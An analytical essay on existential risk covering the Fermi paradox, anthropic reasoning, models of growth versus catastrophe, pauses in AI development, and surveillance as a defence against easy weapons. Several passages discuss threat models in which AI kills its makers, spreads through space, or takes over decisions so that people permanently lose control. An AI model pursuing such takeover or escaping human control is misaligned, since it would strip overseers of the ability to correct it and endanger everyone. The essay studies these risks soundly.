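A more serious problem is that an AI that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett himself notes that machines would be very well suited to space travel. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably also expand. It contrasts this with Martin Rees and Mario Livio's suggestion that AI might not expand, because evolution need not have shaped it as it shaped living things.

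There has been plenty of time for self-replicating machines to spread. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) discusses a paper by the astronomer David Kipping, who thinks an estimate that such machines could fill a galaxy in 650,000 years is still viable. He asks why they haven't spread to other galaxies. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery says people might learn to build self-replicating machines before they have the engines to send them to the stars. Destroying the civilisation at home would not stop probes that had already left.

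Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that AI makes the silence harder to explain. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 million kilowatt-hours, which a large power station could generate in half a day. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in ten million years. He expects that some civilisations would want a distant backup of their knowledge, even if most saw no point in sending probes. He concludes that probably no civilisation close enough to reach us ever developed a self-sustaining machine industry in space.

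Other writers expect machines to stay at home. Ivliev reports an argument by Sergey Popov, also from 2026, that civilisations would expand mainly for prestige or romance, and that rational AI advisers would talk them out of it. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that civilisations die out because their populations shrink, and that their machines then stop because they were only tools. He takes the lack of visible machines as a sign that machines don't become conscious. But a machine, like a bacterium, doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, and there may never have been other civilisations to build such machines.

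Popov could be right about most AI systems and still not explain the silence. Suppose that AI destroyed 1,000 civilisations in our galaxy, and that each AI had only a 1 per cent chance of spreading. The chance that none of them would spread is about one in 23,000. If there were only ten such civilisations, that chance would be 90 per cent, but then civilisations must already be rare for some other reason.

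Ivliev's probes might also be too small and quiet for us to notice. Searches for galaxies that give off unusual amounts of waste heat would miss them, and nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids thoroughly. So the absence of huge engineering projects is stronger evidence against AI that uses all the energy it can get than against AI in general.

AI could destroy a civilisation and still leave the sky silent if it failed along with its makers. Today's systems would soon stop if nobody ran the power stations or replaced broken chips. But for this to explain the silent sky, AI would nearly always have to be capable enough to bring down a civilisation yet unable to survive without it.

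An engineered pathogen would more easily leave a silent planet. A virus can't build a transmitter or a spacecraft, and even mirror bacteria spreading through soil and sea would be hard to see from another star. But killing everyone would be difficult, since some people would be isolated and others might be resistant. A disease that wiped out humans would probably spare other intelligent animals, such as crows and octopuses. The Earth may have another billion years for a new intelligent species to evolve, and a similar disaster would then have to happen again for the planet to stay silent. AI that helped people make engineered pathogens before machines could look after themselves would fit the silence better than a hostile superintelligence.

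### Does our existence put the filter ahead?

Katja Grace argued that our own existence is evidence that most of the filter lies ahead. Her reasoning uses the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like you. She set out the argument in a blog post, *SIA doomsday* (2010), and developed it in a thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010).

Suppose an early filter and a late filter seem equally likely at first. If the filter is early, only one planet in the galaxy ever reaches our stage, and its inhabitants settle other stars. If it is late, 1,000 planets reach our stage, and all but one destroy themselves. The late filter puts 1,000 times as many civilisations in our position, so under the self-indication assumption it becomes 1,000 times as likely as the early one. Our chance of ever settling other stars then falls from about 50 per cent to 0.2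 per cent.

Hanson accepted the argument. In *Very Bad News*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges. The argument applies only to disasters that leave a silent sky. One conclusion in a discussion under *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* is that such disasters deserve more attention relative to dangers such as AI, which would not necessarily stop a visible expansion.

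*SIA won't doom you* objects that the simple version of the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and its age affects what we can infer from the silence. If civilisations could only have arisen recently, some might already be spreading even though we haven't seen them yet.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* considers the possibility that advanced civilisations run simulations containing people like us. A single civilisation that survived might simulate far more such people than ever lived on ordinary planets. In that case, the self-indication assumption would instead favour theories on which some civilisations get past the filter.

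Rejecting the assumption removes Grace's reason for expecting a late filter. The silence is then mostly evidence that life is rare, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found. Their result depends on not using the assumption, because it would count heavily against theories on which hardly anyone exists. The choice also affects the anthropic shadow, since someone who accepts the assumption has a reason to treat long survival as evidence of low risk, given that safer worlds contain more survivors. But that person must also reckon with Grace's argument for a late filter.

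Grace found that one of the alternatives also reliably raised the estimated risk of extinction, while the results from another, the self-sampling assumption, varied. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains that this leads to the doomsday argument, which the self-indication assumption avoids. If about 100 billion people have been born, you had an even chance of being among the first 100 billion if the final total will be 200 billion, but a one in 1,000 chance if it will be 100 trillion. This multiplies the odds of the smaller total relative to the larger one by 500. That would be a reason to expect a short future even if no other civilisation had ever existed.

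## Does faster progress raise or lower the total danger?

A civilisation that expects dangerous technologies can try to get through the dangerous period quickly or hold back from entering it. Which is safer depends largely on whether the danger builds up with time or with each new discovery.

### Danger by the year and danger by the discovery

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk adds up with each year people spend in a situation, such as living with large nuclear arsenals, while a transition risk comes once, when a new technology arrives.

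Suppose 100 discoveries lie ahead and each carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of surviving all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, whether they take a decade or a thousand years. Now suppose the discoveries are harmless, but the world faces a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year until the hundredth discovery makes it safe. At one discovery a year, the chance of survival is again 37 per cent. At two a year, the dangerous period lasts only 50 years and the chance rises to 61 per cent. At one every two years, the period lasts 200 years and the chance falls to 13 per cent.

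Haste could also make each discovery more dangerous, because people have less time to learn from one before the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, allow for this with an exponent, $\zeta$, for how steeply the hazard from new discoveries rises with the pace of discovery. Let $v$ be the pace, with today's as 1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the total state and transition risk at today's pace. The total danger is then

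$$H = \frac{a}{v} + b\,v^{\zeta-1},$$

and the chance of survival is $e^{-H}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, the pace makes no difference to transition risk. If it is 2, doubling the pace doubles that risk. With $\zeta = 2$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the results are:

| Pace of progress | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Half of today's | 18% |
| Today's | 37% |
| Twice today's | 45% |
| Four times today's | 37% |

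If $a$ and $b$ swap values, the safest pace is half of today's. Nobody has measured either number, so we can't use the formula to decide whether to speed up or slow down.

In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, presents the paper as a case against slowing down. But the safest rate could be above zero and still be lower than today's.

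The formula also assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protections improve on a fixed timetable and divide the hazard by roughly the square of the time elapsed. If the underlying danger grows as the square root of time, the total hazard over all future years is finite, and civilisation may last. If faster research makes the danger grow as time to the power of 1.5, the total is infinite, and disaster is certain.

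### When slowing down helps

Slowing down adds to state risk, so it reduces the total danger only if people use the extra time to make the later steps safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a case based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this case, AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly all cognitive work in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. Half the danger comes from running the current model and half from advancing to stronger ones.

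In this case, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 40 per cent. The existing model keeps running but adds only a little danger because it is weak, and a year of safety research makes all its successors safer. However, Gan assumed the 40 per cent, taking it from the forecasters, and calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard to reach it. With research half as productive, the same formula gives a risk of 57 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to 76 per cent.

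The timing of a pause also matters. By the end of the 18 months, just running the strongest model carries a hazard equivalent to a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month. Pausing training then would do little good unless developers also stopped using the model.

The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's risk at around 1 per cent a month, and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan calculates that a regulator could guarantee both a similar cap and a delay of no more than a year only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed, but nobody knows whether it is.

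Pausing one dangerous field while work on protections continues is more promising than a general slowdown, because it gives a civilisation more time to prepare without delaying the preparations. This is the idea behind differential technological development.

### Can a society get rich enough to be safe?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main argument for growth is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their model, $A$ is the most that people could consume with current technology, and $x$ is the share that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for protection. Consumption $C$ and the hazard rate $\delta$ are

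$$C = Ax, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall level of danger. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, as in their simulation. If technology doubles and people sacrifice nothing, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption where it was, $x$ halves and the hazard falls to half its old level. This is possible only because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume.

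Whether people choose to do it depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone ten times as rich loses only a tenth as much welfare by giving up 1 per cent of their consumption. A richer person also has a better life to lose. The planner in the model weighs both effects using an ordinary discount rate, with no special concern for the distant future.

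A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, people give up consumption fast enough to make the hazard fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. Their simulation starts in 1949 and uses 2 per cent growth and a $\gamma$ of 1.5. In it, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks at just under 0.18 per cent about 25 years from now. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for good is about 65 per cent.

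That chance is above zero only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. The hazard then eventually falls by a fixed percentage each year:

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g,$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to $1/t$, and the yearly hazards add up without limit. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Either way, catastrophe is certain in the end.

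In the simulation, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine tenths of the remaining danger comes after the hazard peaks. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Stopping growth for good is eventually fatal in this model, because the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year for ever. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* makes the same case in plain language. But with the simulation's numbers, a society that stopped today would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century, against 86 per cent for one that kept growing, and its chance of survival would stay higher for about 300 years. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, objects more generally that stopping might be better if the risk is low now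 and the peak ahead is very high.

Some evidence suggests that wealth makes people more cautious. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of income spent on health and the sharp growth in alternative energy research. But patients who pay for health care get most of the benefit themselves, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, so each country can leave it to others. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a dollar in every million of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulation. Even so, it is far below what the next set of models imply the world should spend.

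### How much risk is growth worth?

While Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which path is safest, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life at about six years of consumption, based on the value Americans place on their lives.

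If $\gamma$ is 1, people should run this AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction in total. If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, they shouldn't use the AI at all, for either value of $\gamma$.

Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble. People either face the whole risk at once or do without the AI. The highest risk of extinction worth accepting is:

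| What the AI brings | $\gamma$ = 1.01 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people soon have most of what money can give them. Longer life can justify more risk because it directly offsets the chance of early death. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

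The 29 per cent figure is a poor argument for haste because it compares taking the gamble now with never taking it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. If ten years of work could cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, people would lose only ten years of the benefits by waiting. His calculation also assumes that a one in ten chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, which many people would reject.

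*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. The best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. In most of the cases he tries, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. The least certain input is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, but there is no good evidence for that figure.

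### When spending doesn't help

In all these models, society can make itself safer by giving up some consumption. But if one person could use a technology to ruin civilisation, as with Bostrom's easy nukes, there might be no bearable sacrifice that would make society safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, $\beta$ would be no larger than $\alpha$, and they accept that catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to almost nothing. In Jones's spending model, if money can't remove any of the risk, the best amount to spend is zero.

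Even a small danger that no spending can reduce changes the long-run result. If lone attackers added a fixed 0.01 per cent a year to the hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the chance of surviving for good would drop from 65 per cent to zero, though the added danger on its own would take about 7,000 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of causing disaster. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones observes that nuclear weapons have been manageable because they are so rare. His equations don't include the number of people who hold a weapon, which matters most in Sotos's formula. Growth could raise that number by making equipment cheaper and education more common.

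The growth model also leaves out rivalry. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version of the model, argues that fear of conquest can make countries build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing AI companies. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on how much the companies already have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems with fixed values might take over decisions before anyone recognises the danger, in which case wealth might never lead to more caution.

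Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result, but they expect growth to help unless the policy failure is both severe and lasting. Their expectation seems reasonable for dangers that governments can reduce gradually, such as unsafe laboratories, but it is much less reassuring about a sudden discovery that anyone could use.

### Is the danger confined to an early period?

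Many people who worry about extinction think the danger is temporary. Sagan called the present a "time of perils". The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would get through its most dangerous period. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He also expected that within a few centuries humanity would either get past the danger or be destroyed by it.

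Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that the value of reducing extinction risk now depends heavily on whether the risk falls later. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent a century afterwards, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries. So someone who thinks the risk is very high now must also expect it to fall a long way for preventing extinction to be as important as many of these writers believe.

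To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a civilisation needs an average hazard of about one in 1.4 million a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, so the human-made danger would have to fall to about the level of the danger from asteroids and volcanoes. In their simulation, the hazard takes roughly 1,900 years after its peak to fall that far. This isn't a forecast, because they chose the values partly to make a clear graph. But even a model in which the danger eventually falls doesn't imply that it lasts only a few centuries.

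Thorstad considers the growth model the best argument for a time of perils, but not a strong one. According to a summary of his later paper, *High risk, low reward*, he objects that the model ties danger to consumption when technology is the more plausible cause, that more work on safety may not be enough to control the risk, and that real governments may not do what is best. He was criticising an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner (2019) first wrote alone. In the newer version, technology raises the hazard directly and the planner can still bring it down, which answers the first objection. The second remains because the model assumes that safety measures can outpace the danger, which nobody has shown for engineered pathogens or strong AI.

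Carl Shulman, who often works with Bostrom, gives a more concrete reply. He expects the chance of extinction to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters, according to *Time of perils*, a forum reference page. That is a good reason to expect better protection, but attackers will have better technology too. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, doubts that dealing with one risk after another can be enough, and defends space settlement against Thorstad's criticism. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing them all would be one in ten billion. But a hostile AI or a war between settlements could strike several at once, so the risks would be far from independent.

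If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is right, people will eventually have every important capability, and few new shocks, and so little transition risk, will remain. But an easy weapon found early would remain a state risk for as long as people could use it, so the end of discovery would bring safety only if people had protections against whatever they had found.

### Do civilisations die of ignorance?

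The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that civilisations perish from too little knowledge. Past societies died of famine or plague because they didn't know how to prevent it, and people have frozen to death within reach of the materials for a fire. We could learn to prevent any disaster that the laws of physics don't make inevitable. New problems will always appear, including ones nobody can foresee, so a society that stops learning will eventually meet one it can't solve. Deutsch also expects open societies to stay ahead of those who want to destroy them, because these enemies suppress criticism and so are slower to correct their mistakes.

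Deutsch is right that standing still isn't safe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* similarly argues that society would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing, but adds that stopping isn't necessarily more dangerous than continuing. Natural disasters give little reason to hurry, because the deadliest are rare. Nuclear weapons and the pathogens that people can already make are better reasons, because they stay dangerous while people wait for defences.

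The best answer to Deutsch is that the order of discoveries matters. A civilisation that learns how to make a plague before it learns how to stop one may die of ignorance in his sense, but its new knowledge would also be a cause of its death. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of long-range missiles, whose danger depends partly on whether an effective missile shield comes before or after many countries have them. Faster research shortens the time between a weapon and its defence if both depend on research, but it helps much less if the defence has to wait for slow institutions.

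Deutsch's account of progress also relies on people surviving their mistakes. When one society starved, others survived and could learn from it, but a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to correct the error. Open societies may well learn faster than their enemies, but a lone attacker with a weapon that is easy to make doesn't need to keep up with them for long.

Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds implausible. He takes the possibility of easily made self-replicating machines more seriously. Deutsch could reply that people might learn to recognise such a recipe in advance and leave it alone, as biologists are trying to do with mirror bacteria. That knowledge would save a civilisation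 only if everyone able to follow the recipe chose not to.

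## How could a civilisation survive an easy and destructive technology?

If a technology let almost anyone ruin civilisation, people could no longer rely on scarce materials or difficult skills for protection. Bostrom considers four other ways to survive. A civilisation could restrict technology, change what people want, police everyone so closely that no attack gets far, or create global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate. How much each would help depends on the danger, roughly as follows:

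| | Easy nukes (type 1) | Safe first strike (type 2a) | Worse global warming (type 2b) | Surprising strangelets (type 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | If people see the danger coming | If rivals stop too | If people can do without it | If somebody suspects the danger |
| Change motives | Very little | Useful, with few governments to persuade | Little | Very little |
| Preventive policing | Essential | Might make things worse | Sometimes useful | Very little |
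| Global governance | Needed if some states won't police | Essential | Essential | Little |

Stopping technology altogether is the least realistic option. Bostrom defines technology so broadly that halting it would end nearly all invention, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular lines of research, but this works only for dangers that people can recognise.

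Changing motives would do little about easy nukes, because a few remaining attackers could be enough to cause disaster. It would help more with a first strike, and Bostrom notes that nuclear rivals would be much less alarming if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For a danger like worse global warming, billions of people would have to change. He imagines a technology that saves each user a share of their income but ruins civilisation if half the world uses it. A saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic and it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

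Bostrom considers policing and global governance the only general remedies, because they don't depend on knowing which technology is coming. The threat of punishment won't deter people who are willing to die, so the police have to stop them beforehand. Policing can't stop a government from launching a first strike, though, and strong control at home may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world would need both remedies, because a single country that refused to watch its people would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom claims only that the two together would deal with most vulnerabilities, with the obvious exception of accidents that nobody foresees.

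### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such thorough policing with an imagined "high-tech panopticon", whose parts he gives deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

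Bostrom says that if the price of monitoring fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP, but he doesn't estimate what the price would be. At $140 per person, monitoring today's population would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

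Accuracy may be a harder problem than cost. Suppose again that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and that each of them tries once to release a pathogen that would ruin civilisation. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would still succeed. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.9987 per cent chance of stopping each one. If they wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand, they would accuse about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but people who had seen no such disaster would probably accept far fewer.

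A civilisation that waits for a clear threat before building a surveillance system might not have time to finish it. Bostrom points out that the system would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain tomorrow how anyone could misuse a new laboratory result. Fear doesn't guarantee action either. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament, and the arms race had cost more than $10 trillion. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance but using little of it until it is needed. He accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

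### When the state is the danger

Bostrom says that vulnerability is one reason to build the panopticon, but he doesn't say that the world should build it. He mostly leaves its dangers aside because they are well known. The panopticon could protect dictators from revolt, let a majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a bad ideology took over a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way.

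The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that these dangers matter even to someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe. Governments have killed tens of millions of their own people, far more than any lone attacker has killed. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years. A world government that killed the same share of the world's population would kill about 1.6 billion people, well above the threshold for devastation.

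Tabarrok compares a world surveillance state to a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Whatever its official purpose, it would have to stay in power to achieve it. That would give it reasons to crush opponents, blame minorities for its failures and suppress inventions that might create rivals. It would also seek nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself. It might not use its power to solve the problems it was meant to solve. Governments already subsidise wasteful farming because farmers are well organised, and a world government would face similar pressure with far more money to give away.

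He argues persuasively that a world state might not stay devoted to preventing catastrophe, but his alternative is weaker. He expects nearly every black ball to have an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine, and wants people to invent quickly and in many directions so that the antidotes come in time. If 1,000 inventions, including a deadly one and its antidote, are drawn one at a time in random order, there is a 50 per cent chance that the deadly one comes before the antidote. If people draw ten at a time, the chance falls only to about 49.5 per cent. Even when both arrive together, people still have to manufacture the antidote and get it to everyone.

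Whether surveillance would lower the total risk depends on how dangerous attackers are without it. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of the risk from attackers but adds a 0.2 per cent yearly chance that the government itself ruins civilisation. If attackers pose a risk of 1 per cent a year, the total falls to 0.3 per cent. If they pose a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total more than doubles, to 0.21 per cent. So someone who thinks the world is only slightly vulnerable should oppose such surveillance on safety grounds alone.

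A tyranny might also be permanent. Tyrannies have ended when foreign armies defeated them, when a ruler died, or when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI police might never refuse an order. If the chance of a tyrant taking over were 0.2 per cent a year and nobody could reverse it, there would be an even chance of permanent tyranny within about 350 years. Bostrom mentions the worse possibility that rulers, who now need workers and soldiers, could replace them with robots and AI police, kill much of the population and stay in power. He thinks they would often have less reason to do so, since their power would already be secure and automation would make everyone richer.

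### Surveillance with limits built in

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would prevent catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are now. He wants very strong guarantees, although nobody can prove such a thing about the real world as they would a theorem. He is surprised by how little harm Apple seems to do, given that it knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have seldom divided the work among organisations with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it leaves designers many obvious improvements to try.

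In his later essay, Nielsen gives two examples of techniques that might help. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a screening service could check a DNA order without reading it. A physical zero-knowledge proof could let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. In a version that Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed in 2014, the inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. The owner has already loaded the detectors with the reverse of the expected pattern, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform result that reveals nothing, while a fake leaves visible marks. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use with which warhead, so the owner can't rig them without risking being caught.

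Both techniques are used to answer a narrow question that everyone has agreed on in advance. A panopticon would have to recognise unfamiliar dangers in ordinary life, and somebody would have to decide what counted as dangerous. Encryption can stop an official from reading a file, but a dictator could still add political protest to the list of forbidden acts. Nielsen accepts that we don't yet know how to design surveillance so that it protects humane values.

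### Smaller measures

Bostrom would start with measures that don't require mass surveillance. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, check customers and laboratory staff, protect whistleblowers and strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom argues that attackers can look for a country with looser rules, and that the rules focus on samples even though information and techniques increasingly matter more.

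Several imperfect checks can work well together. If an attacker has to get past four, and each independently stops 80 per cent of attackers, only 0.16 per cent get through. But the checks aren't independent for a trusted insider such as Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, who already had access to anthrax through his job. The checks are most useful against outsiders with no record of laboratory work.

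### Protective technology first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He suggests speeding up ways to monitor outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

The idea may be very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the followers of the philosopher Mozi in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities to defend themselves. Their efforts did not stop the state of Qin from conquering all its rivals by 221 BC.

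Clean energy is a more encouraging precedent. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) use it as evidence that deliberately changing when technologies arrive can reduce harm. They would favour defences, ways of making a risky technology safer, and substitutes with similar benefits and less danger. For instance, a company that can make mirror-image drugs chemically has less reason to want mirror bacteria. They conclude that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". But clean energy was a favourable case, because scientists had warned about climate change for decades and the substitute produced something people already wanted to buy.

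Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for a similar approach, which he called "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and he prefers those that don't depend on a central authority. This approach avoids much of the problem with states that worries Tabarrok, because cleaner air protects people without anyone watching them. But like differential development in general, it can't help against a weapon that has no defence.

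Nielsen objects that neither man solves the practical problem of giving companies a reason to do this when markets supply too little of the safety that protects everyone. One remedy he considers is a tax on danger. If an AI model added a one in 10,000 chance per year of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people, it would cause 140 expected deaths a year, and at $10 million a life the tax would be $1.4 billion a year. Nobody knows such a probability to within a factor of ten, so a reasonable tax might be anything from $140 million to $14 billion. He also expects some harmful systems to come from volunteers or anonymous groups, who would have no money to tax.

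### Knowing what to slow down

All of this assumes that people can tell which technologies are dangerous. Nielsen quotes von Neumann, who thought it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen agrees, and cites quantum mechanics, which led to modern electronics as well as nuclear weapons.

Dangers usually become clearer as a technology gets closer to use. Nobody in 1925 could have foreseen a bomb in the equations of quantum mechanics, but within weeks of learning about fission in early 1939, physicists were discussing one. By then they had little time to prevent it. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change but its effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change.

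Even good reviewers could stop many more harmless projects than dangerous ones. If 1,000 research projects include ten dangerous ones, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those while wrongly stopping 5 per cent of the rest, they stop eight dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones. Some of the 50 might have led to defences. Tabarrok adds that bans restrain the wrong people. Companies that want laser enrichment for nuclear power would obey a ban on it, but North Korea would not. These are good reasons to keep bans narrow, but not to treat all research alike, since some defensive work, such as developing air filters, is easy to distinguish from work on biological weapons.

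### Does restraint work?

Szilard began asking physicists to keep quiet about fission early in 1939. Some agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April it published evidence that a chain reaction was possible, which led others to publish too. A second attempt in 1940 went better. American journals held back papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists later got a discouraging result with their own graphite and relied on scarce heavy water, so this secret may have slowed them down. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

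Biologists managed a more complete pause. In 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Scientists gave up little, because the pause had lasted only months, few laboratories could do the work, and most research soon resumed. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

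The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. It already had nuclear weapons, officials doubted that biological ones would be much use in battle, and they didn't want to encourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but it didn't provide for inspections. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials there blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

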